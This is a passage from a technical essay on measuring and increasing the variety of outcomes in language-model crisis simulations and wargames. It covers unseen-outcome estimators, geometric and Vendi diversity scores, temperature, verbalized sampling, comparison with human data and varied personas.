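which is the expected unseen probability after n − 1 runs. With a couple of hundred runs, one run more or less makes almost no difference, so f₁/n is a good estimate of the unseen probability. In the example, it is 5/200 = 0.025. The next run has roughly a one-in-40 chance of taking a course that none of the first 200 took. The standard error is about √5/200 ≈ 0.011, so the real chance could easily be half or nearly twice as high.

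This estimate covers all unseen classes together. For one ending that the researcher named in advance and that never occurred, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.5%. That limit still applies when every observed class has occurred at least twice, in which case the Good-Turing estimate is zero even though some classes may be missing.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest and have seen only some of them. One of their methods, Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, also uses f₂, the number of classes that have appeared exactly twice. Write xᵢ = nqᵢ for the expected number of runs in class i. For classes of low probability, the expected numbers seen zero times, once and twice are approximately

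f₀ ≈ Σ e^(−xᵢ), f₁ ≈ Σ xᵢe^(−xᵢ), f₂ ≈ ½ Σ xᵢ²e^(−xᵢ).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂, so the number of unseen classes, f₀, is at least f₁²/(2f₂). Chao1 adds this minimum to the number of classes already seen. In the example no class appeared exactly twice, so the formula would require division by zero. A bias-corrected version avoids this:

S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 8 + (5 × 4)/2 = 18,

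where S is the number of observed classes. The simulator can therefore probably produce at least ten more courses of events. The figure is very rough, though. If one of the 150 settlements had been a second coup, f₁ would be 4 and f₂ would be 1, and the estimate would drop to 11.

Both estimates depend on how the researcher defines the classes. If every distinct text is its own class, all 200 runs are unique, so the Good-Turing estimate is 1 and Chao1 gives 20,100 classes. These values show only that the model rarely writes the same text twice. Classification errors also matter, because a wrongly labelled run often becomes a class of its own. If two of the five single runs were settlements that a model had misclassified, correcting them would lower the Good-Turing estimate to 0.015 and Chao1 to 9. Researchers should therefore read the runs that occur only once before calculating either estimate.

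Neither estimate can detect an outcome that the simulator cannot produce. Suppose 3% of real crises of this kind end in a coup, but the top-p setting excludes a token that every description of a coup requires. The simulator then gives a coup zero probability, so coups add nothing to any of the sums above. The Good-Turing estimate covers only classes that the simulator could produce in further runs. With enough runs, every such class will have appeared at least twice, and the estimate will be zero even though 3% of the target distribution is missing.

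The estimates also require independent runs from one fixed configuration. If researchers change the prompt whenever the runs become repetitive, the number of single occurrences no longer indicates how much unseen behavior any one version of the simulator could still produce.

### Distances, volumes and gaps

Class counts don't measure how different the classes are. Two slightly different settlements add as much to the count as a settlement and a nuclear war. Geometric measures account for these differences by giving each run a position in a space.

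*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross et al., 2026) applied six such measures to populations of simulated people. Each persona answered a questionnaire, for example about job losses caused by AI, on a five-point scale. Its average answers on two or three themes were its coordinates. A researcher could place wargame runs in the same way, with axes such as the intensity of fighting and the number of countries involved.

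The mean pairwise distance is the average distance between runs over all pairs, and the minimum pairwise distance is the distance between the closest pair. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the runs, and its volume measures how far they extend. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no runs.

Coverage is the share of the space that lies close to at least one run. Paglieri and colleagues define "close" by calibrating a radius on evenly spread populations of the same size as the one being measured. They generate each population with a Sobol sequence, which leaves smaller gaps than random draws do, and find the smallest radius at which balls around its points contain at least 99% of the reference points. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the average radius. Then they draw 10,000 random positions and calculate the share that lies within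 this radius of a member of the real population.

Each of these measures can be misleading, even on a single axis. Let 0 stand for complete calm and 1 for all-out war, and consider four sets of 200 runs. The coverage radius is 0.0025, so 200 evenly spaced runs can cover the whole axis.

| Positions of the 200 runs | Mean distance | Minimum distance | Hull | Largest gap (radius) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
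| Evenly spaced | 0.34 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 100% |
| 100 at 0 and 100 at 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 198 at 0.5, one at 0 and one at 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 190 at 0.5 and ten evenly spaced | 0.02 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.5% |

A set with only two courses of events, total calm and all-out war, has the highest mean distance, well above that of the evenly spaced runs. The hull is as large as possible whenever one run lies at each extreme, wherever the other 198 are. Paglieri and colleagues warn of this weakness. They also found that the minimum distance was the noisiest of their measures, because one near-duplicate is enough to bring it close to zero. Removing runs can increase the minimum distance. Keeping only every twentieth of the evenly spaced runs would raise it from 0.005 to 0.1.

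The largest gap depends only on which positions the runs occupy, not on how many runs occupy each. In the last row, 95% of the runs are identical, but the gap is the same as for ten evenly spaced runs. Coverage is harder to inflate with a few unusual runs, but it doesn't measure whether the runs are plausible. A program that wrote 200 absurd stories with evenly spaced intensities would score 100%, while 200 independent runs from a simulator in which every intensity is equally likely would cover only about 63% of the axis, because random draws leave gaps.

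With few runs, calibrated coverage can also make a collapsed population look better than it is. Paglieri and colleagues used 25 personas at a time, so each ball had a large radius. The best generator's personas had a hull volume of 0.25 and covered 72% of the space. Personas described only by a name had a hull volume of 0.01 but still covered 37%. The radius is smaller for larger populations. When the best generator produced 100 personas instead of 25, coverage on the test questionnaires fell from 82% to 59%, although the hull volume nearly doubled. Researchers can therefore compare coverage only between sets of the same size.

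The sixth measure is the KL divergence between the population and an evenly spread reference. It suits a designer who wants every kind of person to appear equally often, but it can be misleading for a simulation meant to estimate probabilities. If 95% of real crises of some kind end in calm, a perfect simulator's outcomes would be far from the even reference, and those of a simulator that produces far too many wars could be closer to it.

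Geometric measures also work poorly on raw text embeddings. A set of 200 points spans at most 199 dimensions, so its convex hull has zero volume in a 768-dimensional embedding space. Distances between embeddings reflect differences in style as well as events, and a shared topic makes texts look alike, as in the Artificial Hivemind study.

### The Vendi score and determinants

The Vendi score combines the effective number of classes with degrees of similarity. Let K be a table of similarities between runs, in which Kᵢⱼ is 1 for identical runs and 0 for completely different ones. For n runs, let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of K/n, which are never negative for a suitable similarity function and add up to 1. The score is

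V = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ ).

The Vendi score ranges from 1, if all runs are identical, to the number of runs n, if they have nothing in common. When runs in the same class have a similarity of 1 and runs in different classes have a similarity of 0, it equals the entropy-based number of classes. For the example with 200 runs, it would be 2.3. It doesn't need predefined classes, which is useful when nobody knows in advance what may happen in a simulation.

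However, the score depends on the choice of similarity function. Suppose 200 runs tell the same story, but their wording differs enough that each pair has a similarity of 0.5. One eigenvalue is then 0.5025 and the other 199 are 0.0025 each, so the score is about 28, although a reader would find only one course of events. The score can also be too low if an embedding puts different outcomes close together. If half the runs end in peace and half in war, and the similarity between the two kinds is 0.8, the score is only 1.4.

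Determinant scores start from the same table of similarities. The determinant of K corresponds to the squared volume that the runs span, so it is largest when each run differs from all the others, and it is zero if two are identical. Fu and colleagues calculate the similarity of two runs from the distance between their descriptors, zᵢ and zⱼ,

Kᵢⱼ = exp( −‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 10 ),

and use the score

D = det( K + ηI )^(1/n), with η = 0.0001,

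where n is the number of successful runs and I is the identity matrix. The small constant η prevents the determinant from being exactly zero.

An exact duplicate multiplies the determinant by less than 0.0002, so the score is very sensitive to repetition. This is a drawback in a Monte Carlo study, where a likely outcome should occur many times. The root also fails to make repetitive groups of different sizes comparable, as it is meant to do. Two identical successful runs have a score of 0.0141, while eight have a score of 0.0004. A group with only two successes, both by the same route, would therefore score higher than 0.0079, the highest average that Fu and colleagues report for any trained agent.

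This affects comparisons of agents with different success rates, because an agent that fails more often can get a higher diversity score without finding any new route. Differences in success rate probably do not explain all of Fu and colleagues' results, because one of their agents had the same success rate as the standard agent, 91.6%, and more than twice its determinant score on both descriptors. When the effect is smaller, the choice of formula can determine whether diversity appears to rise or fall. With the presence penalty, the average distance between locations rose, but the determinant score for locations fell from 0.0025 to 0.0021.

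### Diversity scores for task agents

Several of the newest measures for trajectories come from work on agents that have to complete a task. Their purpose is to ensure that an agent has another way to succeed when its usual one fails. Ko and colleagues define effective strategy diversity as

ESD = U/K,

where K is the number of valid runs and U is the number of different classes among the successful ones. A second version replaces U with the entropy-based number of successful classes, so it falls when most successes follow the same route. Both scores are zero if no run succeeds.

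The definition suits that purpose because an agent gets a high score only if it succeeds often and in different ways. Higher scores were also accompanied by a practical advantage in two tests. In the navigation game, Ko and colleagues replaced one action in the middle of a successful run and let the agent continue. Their agent, which had the highest diversity score, reached the goal in 75.2% of cases, compared with 69.7% for an agent with standard preference training. Fu and colleagues made some locations unavailable and found that training for varied routes raised the success rate from 77.9% to 85.4%.

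ESD ignores differences among failed runs, which matter in a study of rare disasters. If "success" means a peaceful settlement, every coup and border war counts as a failed run and adds nothing to U. In the example with 200 runs, if the settlement, the standoff and the partition counted as successes, ESD would be 3/200 whether the other five runs were five different disasters or the same one five times. A researcher could instead count war as the success and measure the different routes to it, but if war is rare, there would be few runs to count.

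ESD also falls as the number of runs grows, because new classes become harder to find. If the shares in the example were the simulator's true probabilities, 20 runs would on average contain 3.2 classes and 200 runs would contain 6.2. If every class counted as a success, the same simulator would have an ESD of 0.16 with 20 runs and 0.03 with 200. Ko and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every agent the same number of runs.

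In robotics, *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seeks variety only among successful trajectories, because an agent trained to maximise diversity may learn distinct but useless behaviours, such as reaching for several different wrong places. A crisis simulation needs a comparable filter, since absurd events would raise almost every score described so far. The filter should test whether a course of events could really happen, whether or not it ends well. Plausibility is harder to check than success in a household task, especially if the judge is a model that tends to reject unusual events.

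### Comparison with real trajectories

The measures so far use only the simulated runs, so they cannot show whether the runs are more repetitive than reality. If a certain kind of real crisis nearly always ends in talks, an effective number of 1.7 may be correct. To find out, a researcher needs a reference sample of real cases or of games with human players.

When trajectories are grouped into classes, recall is the share of reference cases whose class also occurs among the simulated runs, and precision is the share of simulated runs whose class also occurs in the reference sample. A simulator that produces only ordinary settlements can have perfect precision and poor recall. Low precision is harder to interpret, since a simulated coup may have no match in the reference sample because it is unrealistic or because the sample is small.

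When simulated runs and real cases are positions in a space, researchers have to decide how close a run must be to a real case to cover it. A common approach is to draw a ball around each simulated run, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other simulated runs. Recall is then the share of real cases that fall inside at least one ball. A single outlier can inflate recall. Suppose the real cases are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, while 199 simulated runs are at 0 and one is at 1. With k = 1, the ball around the run at 1 has a radius of 1 and contains every real case, so recall is 100%. Researchers can prevent this by drawing the balls around the real cases and checking whether each contains a simulated run, because the outlier then counts only for the real cases near it.

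Paglieri and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method to compare 100 personas from each generator with the answers of 1,000 people to a personality questionnaire. The personas with only a name all lay within the range of the human answers but covered just 28.1% of the human distribution, while those of the best generator covered 62.9%. Checking only whether each persona was realistic would have given the name-only personas a perfect score. The human answers came from online personality tests, so even personas that covered them fully might not cover the general population.

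The reference sample limits what these comparisons can detect. The Taiwan Strait wargame produced only 48 human games. If an event occurs in 1% of such games, there is a 62% chance that none of the 48 contains it, in which case a simulation that can never produce it would lose nothing in recall. Even in a sample of 1,000 real cases, an outcome with a probability of 0.001 would occur once on average, and missing that one case would reduce recall only from 100% to 99.9%.

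### Measures that respond to tail events

Most diversity scores change very little when a rare outcome appears or disappears. If the simulator in the example gained another outcome with a probability of 0.001, its entropy-based number of classes would rise from 2.29 to 2.30. The inverse sum of squares, the mean distance and the Vendi score also depend mainly on common events. These scores can help detect general mode collapse, and a very low value suggests that the tail is poorly covered too, but an acceptable value doesn't show that the tail is well covered.

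The plain number of classes, the Good-Turing estimate and Chao1 give more weight to rare events. The hull and the largest gap can respond strongly to a single extreme run. But all of these measures can reflect an event only if it occurs in the sampled runs. In 200 runs, an outcome with a simulator probability of 0.001 has an 82% chance of never occurring, and the scores are then the same as if the simulator could not produce it. None of these measures gives the probability of the outcome in the real system.

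Measuring the steps that lead to the outcome may be more informative. In the earlier example, war required an unusual choice by a leader, a commander and an officer in turn, each with a probability of 0.3 in reality and 0.1 in the simulator. Fifty games with human players would contain 1.35 wars on average, with a 25% chance of none, so comparing the number of wars would reveal little. However, the leader would make the unusual choice, rejecting talks, in about 15 of the 50 games. The 95% interval for 15 out of 50 is 18% to 45%, which excludes the simulator's 10%. The human games could therefore show that the simulated leaders are too cautious even if no war occurred.

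The later steps are harder to measure because only about 15 of the games would reach the commander's decision, and only four or five would reach the officer's. Researchers could start some players at those points to get 50 decisions for each step. But these players would not have rejected talks themselves, so their decisions would miss any tendency for the same reckless people to take several dangerous steps.

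## Widening the runs through prompts, decoding and choice of model

If games with human players show that simulated leaders reject talks too rarely, a researcher can try to make unusual choices more common, with remedies that range from changing one sampling setting to replacing the model. All can make runs differ more, but estimating probabilities also requires the added events to occur about as often as in the target distribution. Most tests of these remedies measure only variety, and most use single answers instead of whole runs.

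### Temperature

The sampling temperature, T, controls how strongly the sampling software favours likely tokens. If the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, the software draws it with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. Suppose a single token decides whether a simulated leader negotiates, mobilises or attacks, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of 1.5, each probability is raised to the power 1/1.5, which gives 0.932, 0.201 and 0.046. Dividing these by their sum gives about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04, so the attack becomes about four times as likely.

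The formula treats all unlikely tokens alike, whether they start a rare but plausible attack or a misspelt word. Suppose a sensible token has a probability of 0.999 and 1,000 senseless ones share the remaining 0.001 equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the chance of a senseless token rises from 0.1% to about 9%, so a passage of 100 such steps would almost certainly contain one. A top-p setting of 0.9 would remove the senseless tokens, but also the leader's attack.

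In theory, sampling at temperature γ could undo the sharpening that typicality bias causes, because it raises π₀^γ to the power 1/γ, which gives π₀ again. For a choice made in one token, a temperature of 2 would turn probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 back into roughly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But it would weaken what the model has learned about quality. If training made a bad answer 22,000 times less likely than an equally typical good one, the bad answer would become only about 150 times less likely.

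Many models' outputs are too concentrated for temperature to make much difference. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. In some tasks, the most likely token was more than e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as likely as the next. Turning such odds into 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but the API allows at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. On a set of survey questions, a temperature of 1.5 reduced the total variation distance from human answers by only 0.015.

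Too little randomness can itself make long texts less coherent. In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, continue a text on the philosopher Heidegger for 4,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, only 6% of the continuations avoided collapse into repetitive patterns, compared with 55% at 1.2. Among the continuations that avoided collapse, two judge models rated those generated at 1.2 as more coherent. A moderate increase in temperature may therefore help in long runs, at least with a small base model. But the experiment used single continuous texts, and a text that doesn't repeat itself can still tell the same story as other runs.

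### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose against mode collapse, changes the question. Instead of asking for one answer, the prompt asks for several answers with a probability for each. In a wargame, a move by the president of Azuristan would then take four steps:

1. The prompt asks for five possible responses to the crisis and the probability of each.
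2. The model writes the list, which might give talks 50%, sanctions 20%, and three other moves 10% each.
3. An ordinary program rescales the probabilities if they do not add up to 1, and draws one response.
4. Only that response goes to the game master and into the record.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model favours one reply to each prompt, but that the kind of reply depends on what the prompt requests. When asked for a joke, the model favours one particular joke, but when asked for five jokes with probabilities, it favours a particular list, which may resemble the range of jokes in its pretraining data. A prompt can also ask for unusual answers, for example by requiring that each have a probability below 10%. Lowering this threshold increased variety further.

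In creative writing, the conference version by Zhang and colleagues reports that verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests and 3.01 for verbalized sampling, and pairs of poems at 1.90 and 2.39. On a 70-billion-parameter model after preference training, the method preserved about 67% of the base model's diversity in poems, compared with 24% for direct requests. It also gave a better balance of diversity and quality than direct requests across temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, so researchers can combine it with changes in temperature. But quality sometimes fell, as with GPT-4.1's poems, which the judge model rated at 63.7 points out of 100, down from 68.6 for direct requests.

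Much of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, raised the rating for jokes to 2.93. In another test, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 answers to questions such as "Name a US state". On average, direct requests covered 10% of the valid answers, plain lists 64% and verbalized sampling 67%. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that asking for all answers in a single response gave the most varied set.

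These tests count every item on a list as a sample, but a simulation run uses only one. The difference is clearest in a dice test. When models were asked directly to roll a six-sided die, their rolls had an average KL divergence of 0.926 from a fair die, which verbalized sampling reduced to 0.027. But each response contained five rolls. A model that always listed the numbers from 1 to 5 would have a divergence of about 0.18, so part of the improvement may come from listing different numbers.

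A simulation can still miss events if the lists of options hardly change from run to run. Five options on each of ten moves allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences of actions, but none of them contains a coup if no list includes one.

### The donation experiment

The most relevant evidence for simulations comes from Zhang and colleagues, who simulated whole conversations and compared their outcomes with human ones. The human conversations came from an earlier study in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of a small payment, up to $2, to the charity Save the Children. Zhang and colleagues kept 939 of these dialogues and set aside 200 for testing. Nine models played the person being persuaded, given the persona of the corresponding human participant, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader.

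On each turn, the model listed possible replies and a program chose one to continue the conversation. In one version, the model always listed five replies and the program drew one according to the stated probabilities. In the other, the model decided how many replies to list and the program chose among them with equal probability. The table includes two measures of error. The distribution gap is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any donation amount, between the shares of simulated and human participants who gave that amount or less. The individual gap is the average difference between a simulated donation and that of the human participant with the same persona.

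| How the simulation chose each reply | Distribution gap | Individual gap | Reading level (US school grade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for one reply | 0.390 | 0.649 | 5.1 |
| List without probabilities | 0.287 | 0.638 | 5.4 |
| Five replies, drawn by stated probability | 0.246 | 0.628 | 5.4 |
| Model decides how many, equal chances | 0.198 | 0.625 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on human dialogues | 0.119 | 0.608 | 3.5 |

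The published averages for the two gaps match the averages over seven of the nine models. Averaged over all nine, the distribution gaps in the first four rows would be 0.42, 0.32, 0.27 and 0.21, so the order of the rows stays the same.

Verbalized sampling spread the outcomes further apart and moved them closer to human data. It also changed how the conversations went. With direct requests, one simulated participant agreed to give $1, and the two sides then exchanged thanks until the end. With verbalized sampling, another offered ten cents, thought about the price of groceries and decided to keep the full $2.

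If both groups contained 200 dialogues from the same distribution, the gap would exceed about 0.14 only 5% of the time. With equal chances, DeepSeek-R1's gap of 0.114 was below that threshold, but the average gap was not. The individual gap hardly changed, so the method improved the spread of donations much more than predictions of what a particular person would give. The replies were also still harder to read than people's replies, which had an average reading level of 3.6.

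Donations of up to $2 are also very different from rare disasters, and a gap of 0.2 is much too large when an event has a probability of 0.001. The experiment tested the choices of one participant, without a game master to determine what happens next. Generating several replies per turn also takes more computation, which is why Zhang and colleagues did not try their more elaborate variants on dialogues.

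### Whether the stated probabilities are accurate

Drawing from a model's stated probabilities gives a realistic simulation only if those probabilities are realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of the states' names in a collection of pretraining text. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that this check covers only closed sets of answers, such as states, countries and programming languages. Frequency in text may also be the wrong standard for a crisis. People write much more about wars than about disputes that faded away, so a model that matched its training text perfectly could overestimate the risk of war.

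Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 Pew Research Center survey questions with people's answers. When the model answered as 100 different personas, the resulting distribution had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the human one. When they asked it once to estimate the distribution, without any personas, the distance was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these estimates were worst, they were closer than the personas' answers, at 0.34 compared with 0.49.

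Tests with other models gave similar results. In most of the experiments in *CogGym* (2026), the distributions that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated were closer to human responses than the distributions of its answers over ten runs. Ten answers give only a rough distribution, which puts repeated sampling at a disadvantage, but the model's answers also varied markedly less than people's. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated distributions tended to be more accurate on nine tasks, but not for models trained specifically to imitate human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when it gave individual answers and last when it stated a distribution. Verbalized sampling could therefore make a simulation worse if its agents use such a model.

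All these tests concern single answers from a population, not what one leader would do on the seventh move of a crisis. They also do not show that the small probabilities are right. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites earlier work in which models mostly expressed their confidence in multiples of 5%. If a game master did the same, it would give an event with a real probability of 0.1% either 0% or 5%, so the event would never occur or would occur 50 times too often. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), asking for several guesses with probabilities can improve calibration, but prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence, and the result depends on the wording.

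In the donation experiment, giving every reply an equal chance brought all nine models closer to the human distribution than using the stated probabilities did. The number of replies differed between the two versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the probabilities. Equal chances can greatly overstate the probability of rare events. In the earlier example of a war that requires three unusual choices, making each choice one of five equally likely options would raise the simulated probability of war from 0.001 to 0.008, closer to the real 0.027. But if each choice had a real probability of 0.01, the real probability of war would be one in a million, and the simulation would still give 0.008. Researchers who widen runs this way have to correct the probabilities afterwards.

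### Rephrased prompts and random strings

A collapsed model's usual answer may change when the prompt changes slightly. Jang and colleagues used this to vary the answers of simulated survey participants. For each call, they randomly chose one of 36 combinations of four orders of the answer options, three phrasings of the question and three ways of placing the persona in the prompt. On the Pew questions, this reduced the distance to the human answers by about a fifth, from 0.46 to 0.36, without extra calls.

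Almost any added variety would bring a collapsed model closer to a spread-out human distribution, so another test compared political groups. In the human survey, Republicans and Democrats differ more on some questions than on others. The correlation between the simulated and real differences rose from 0.57 to 0.68, which suggests that the changes did more than add noise. Rephrasing alone also made answers more varied on open-ended questions, which have no options to reorder, but those answers were not compared with human ones. Rephrasing can only shift probability towards answers that the model could already give.

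The experiments used single answers, but in a wargame a researcher could pick the wording of the opening situation at random for each run. The simulator distribution would then be the average of the distributions for the individual wordings. If one of ten wordings leads to war in 10% of runs and the other nine never do, the estimate is 1%. Recording the wording of each run would show that the result depends on it. Without real data, nobody can tell whether 1% is more accurate than 0% or 10%.

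Meaningless changes to a prompt have almost no effect. When Jang and colleagues varied only the spaces, punctuation and opening words of the survey prompts, the distance from human answers did not fall. A random string in the prompt is therefore unlikely to help unless the prompt also explains how to use it. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) instructs the model to write a random string itself, then convert it into a choice by a fixed rule. For a choice with odds of 70 to 30, the model might turn the string into a number from 0 to 99 and choose the first option if the number is below 70.

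The method can work even when the individual characters are far from random. Suppose each character independently gives an even number with probability 0.9 and an odd one with probability 0.1. The sum of n such numbers is even with probability

(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2.

This is 0.9 for one character but only 0.506 for 20. But the sum remains predictable if the model writes nearly the same string each time. *String Seed of Thought* reports that models came close to the requested probabilities, and that highly capable models did best. Jang and colleagues had less success when they asked GPT-4o to follow a sampling procedure step by step, because the random number it chose at the start was already biased. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

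A researcher could avoid the bias by having a program write the string and put it in the prompt. The model would still have to apply the rule correctly, and the requested odds would still have to be realistic.

### Chance events drawn by a program

For a patrol, a storm or an equipment failure, the game master can describe the possible results and their probabilities, have a program draw one, and continue the story from there. If a border patrol has a 70% chance of passing safely, a 25% chance of getting lost and a 5% chance of coming under fire, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. The patrol passes safely if the number is below 0.70, gets lost if it is from 0.70 to 0.95, and comes under fire if it is higher.

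This division of labour suits current models. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o missed the requested distributions by an average of 0.43 to 0.52 when it drew one answer at a time, but by only 0.03 when it wrote out the distribution. The prompt had already stated the probabilities, so the test shows only that a model can pass the right numbers to a program, not that it can judge how likely an event is.

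The researcher can also decide in advance when the program makes a random draw and with what odds, so that the game master cannot skip the draw for a risky patrol. Fixed rules make the assumptions visible, so others can try different odds.

External draws guarantee that chance events follow the stated odds. They do not make the leaders' decisions more varied, and the odds may still be wrong. Researchers would need a comparison like the donation experiment to find out whether complete games with external draws end more like human ones.

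Training can also make a model's own random draws more accurate. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning 12 models on artificial examples reduced their sampling errors by a median factor of two to four on types of distributions they had not been trained on. When the odds of an event are known, drawing the outcome with a program is simpler and uses those odds exactly.

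### Changes inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can change how it works without retraining it. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) identified weights that matter more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for prompts such as "Be precise", and increased them. They tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When asked for unrelated words, the unmodified models drew 25.5% of their words from their ten most frequent ones. Increasing the weights reduced this share by 10.2 percentage points.

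The effect on longer answers was smaller. Similarity among ideas for game-show challenges fell by 5.5% within models and 6.3% between them. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge dropped by about three percentage points, and human raters found the models' suggested uses for everyday objects more original but less useful. The experiments used single answers and did not test whether the distribution of answers came closer to people's. Losing factual accuracy is also a serious drawback in a game master that has to keep track of troops and treaties.

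Du and Tanaka-Ishii instead intervene while the model is writing. Their method, Reinforced Mode Regulation, finds persistent patterns in the model's stored internal values and weakens them before they dominate the text. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of 1,000-token continuations that avoided collapse rose from 8% to 56%. The method could keep a long run from getting stuck, but they left dialogues with several turns to future work. They measured repetition within a text, so their results do not show whether separate runs become more different.

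### Several models, or less heavily tuned ones

A researcher can also divide the runs among several models. As with several wordings, the simulator distribution is then an average over the models, and an event is possible if at least one model can produce it. The estimate depends on which models the researcher included, so the researcher should report the results for each model alongside the average.

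Liu and colleagues compared 18 open models and scored 50 answers per question for both variety and quality. No single model was best on every question. On requests from real chatbot users, the best model overall reached 23.8% of the highest possible score. Taking half of the answers from each of the two best models raised this to 25.6%. On a smaller set of selected questions, however, mixing lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%. Choosing the best model for each question would have reached 33.0% on the user requests, but that requires knowing the best model in advance. A program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%.

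These modest gains are consistent with Parikh's census, which suggests that models share many of their most frequent answers. The scores also cover only answers to single prompts and do not measure how close those answers are to human ones. In the simulated markets of Henning and colleagues, whole runs could be compared with human ones, and even groups of several different models did not reliably produce large bubbles. Mixing models within a run may still make agents less likely to fail together, but the models' shared errors limit the benefit.

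Base models offer a larger change. Jang and colleagues asked three base models and their chatbot versions to draw from stated distributions. The average distance from the target was 0.19 for the base version of Llama and 0.34 for the chatbot, compared with 0.20 and 0.45 for Mistral and 0.20 and 0.54 for Qwen. But the base models were not reliable either, and each missed the target by at least 0.30 on the two tasks with five unequal options. These experiments tested single draws from artificial distributions and did not compare the models with human behaviour.

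Base models are also harder to use as agents. They continue text and have not been trained to follow instructions, so a base model playing the president may also write the premier's reply, or drop the persona halfway through the game. Fortier and colleagues found that a chatbot-style opening alone made base models' metaphors much more alike, so the prompts that turn a base model into a usable agent may remove some of its variety. Jang and colleagues created intermediate models by applying only part of the weight changes from tuning. The more of these changes they applied, the less accurately the models sampled. An intermediate model might be a useful compromise, but they did not test how well it plays a role.

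Training a model on human behaviour may work better than using a base model. In the donation experiment, the Llama model trained on 739 human dialogues had only 8 billion parameters, but its distribution gap was smaller than the average for verbalized sampling. Its replies were also closest to people's in reading level. Such training is the most direct way to bring simulated outcomes closer to human ones, but it requires records of people in the simulated situation, which studies of international crises usually lack.

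## Widening the runs through varied personas

A persona changes an agent's choices because the model reads it before drawing each action. In the Concordia simulations of Paglieri and colleagues, the model answers three questions for every action: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what such a person would do in it. In the same crisis, the answer to the second question is different for a premier of Crimsonia who is a former general than for one who is a former trade negotiator, so the answer to the third may differ too.

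A researcher who wants runs to differ can choose new personas for each run. The probability of an outcome φ is then a weighted average,

Q(φ) = Σ wᵢ Q(φ | i),

where wᵢ is the share of runs with combination i of personas, and Q(φ | i) is the probability of the outcome in those runs. In Hogan and Brennen's wargame, two doves went to war in 5% of runs and two hawks in 70%. If nine runs in ten have two doves and one has two hawks, the estimated probability of war is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 11.5%. If both pairs are equally common, it is 37.5%. The estimate therefore depends on how often each persona appears as well as on how it acts.

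### Density matching and support coverage

Density matching gives each kind of person the same share in the simulation as in the real population. Support coverage aims to include every kind of person who could plausibly exist, however rare. Paglieri and colleagues argue for support coverage in stress tests, because a few unusual people often cause the worst failures and density matching includes hardly any of them.

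Suppose that 2% of leaders are aggressive and have a 0.5 probability of attacking in a certain crisis, while all others have a probability of 0.001. The true probability of an attack is about 0.011. A researcher who draws 25 leaders at random and reuses them in every run has a 60% chance of drawing no aggressive leader. In that case, the estimate approaches 0.001 as runs are added, about one eleventh of the true value. Another researcher covers the range with five types of leader, one of them aggressive, and uses each equally often. This simulation gives a probability of about 0.101, about nine times the true value.

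Drawing a new leader for each run would solve the first researcher's problem, since 1,000 runs would include about 20 aggressive leaders. But this works only if the source of personas contains such leaders, and a language model asked for varied characters may rarely write one. Paglieri and colleagues point out that researchers can resample a broad population to match any target shares, though this requires knowing the shares.

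### How Persona Generators works

Paglieri and colleagues searched for a program that can write a varied set of personas for any situation, instead of writing one set themselves. They began with 50 questionnaires that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on subjects from village life in rural Japan to the morale of Greek soldiers at Troy. Each describes a situation and lists the axes along which people may differ. One is set in 2035, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) has taken over most office work. Its axes are how threatening and how promising people find the change.

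The generator receives the situation, the axes and the number of personas, and works in two stages. In the first, a model writes short descriptions one after another and assigns each persona a position on each axis. It has access to the earlier descriptions, so it can avoid repeating them. In the second, it expands all the descriptions into full personas in parallel, which saves time. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, writes the descriptions and personas, then answers the questionnaire as each persona. The simulation clears the agent's memory after every question so that one answer does not influence the next.

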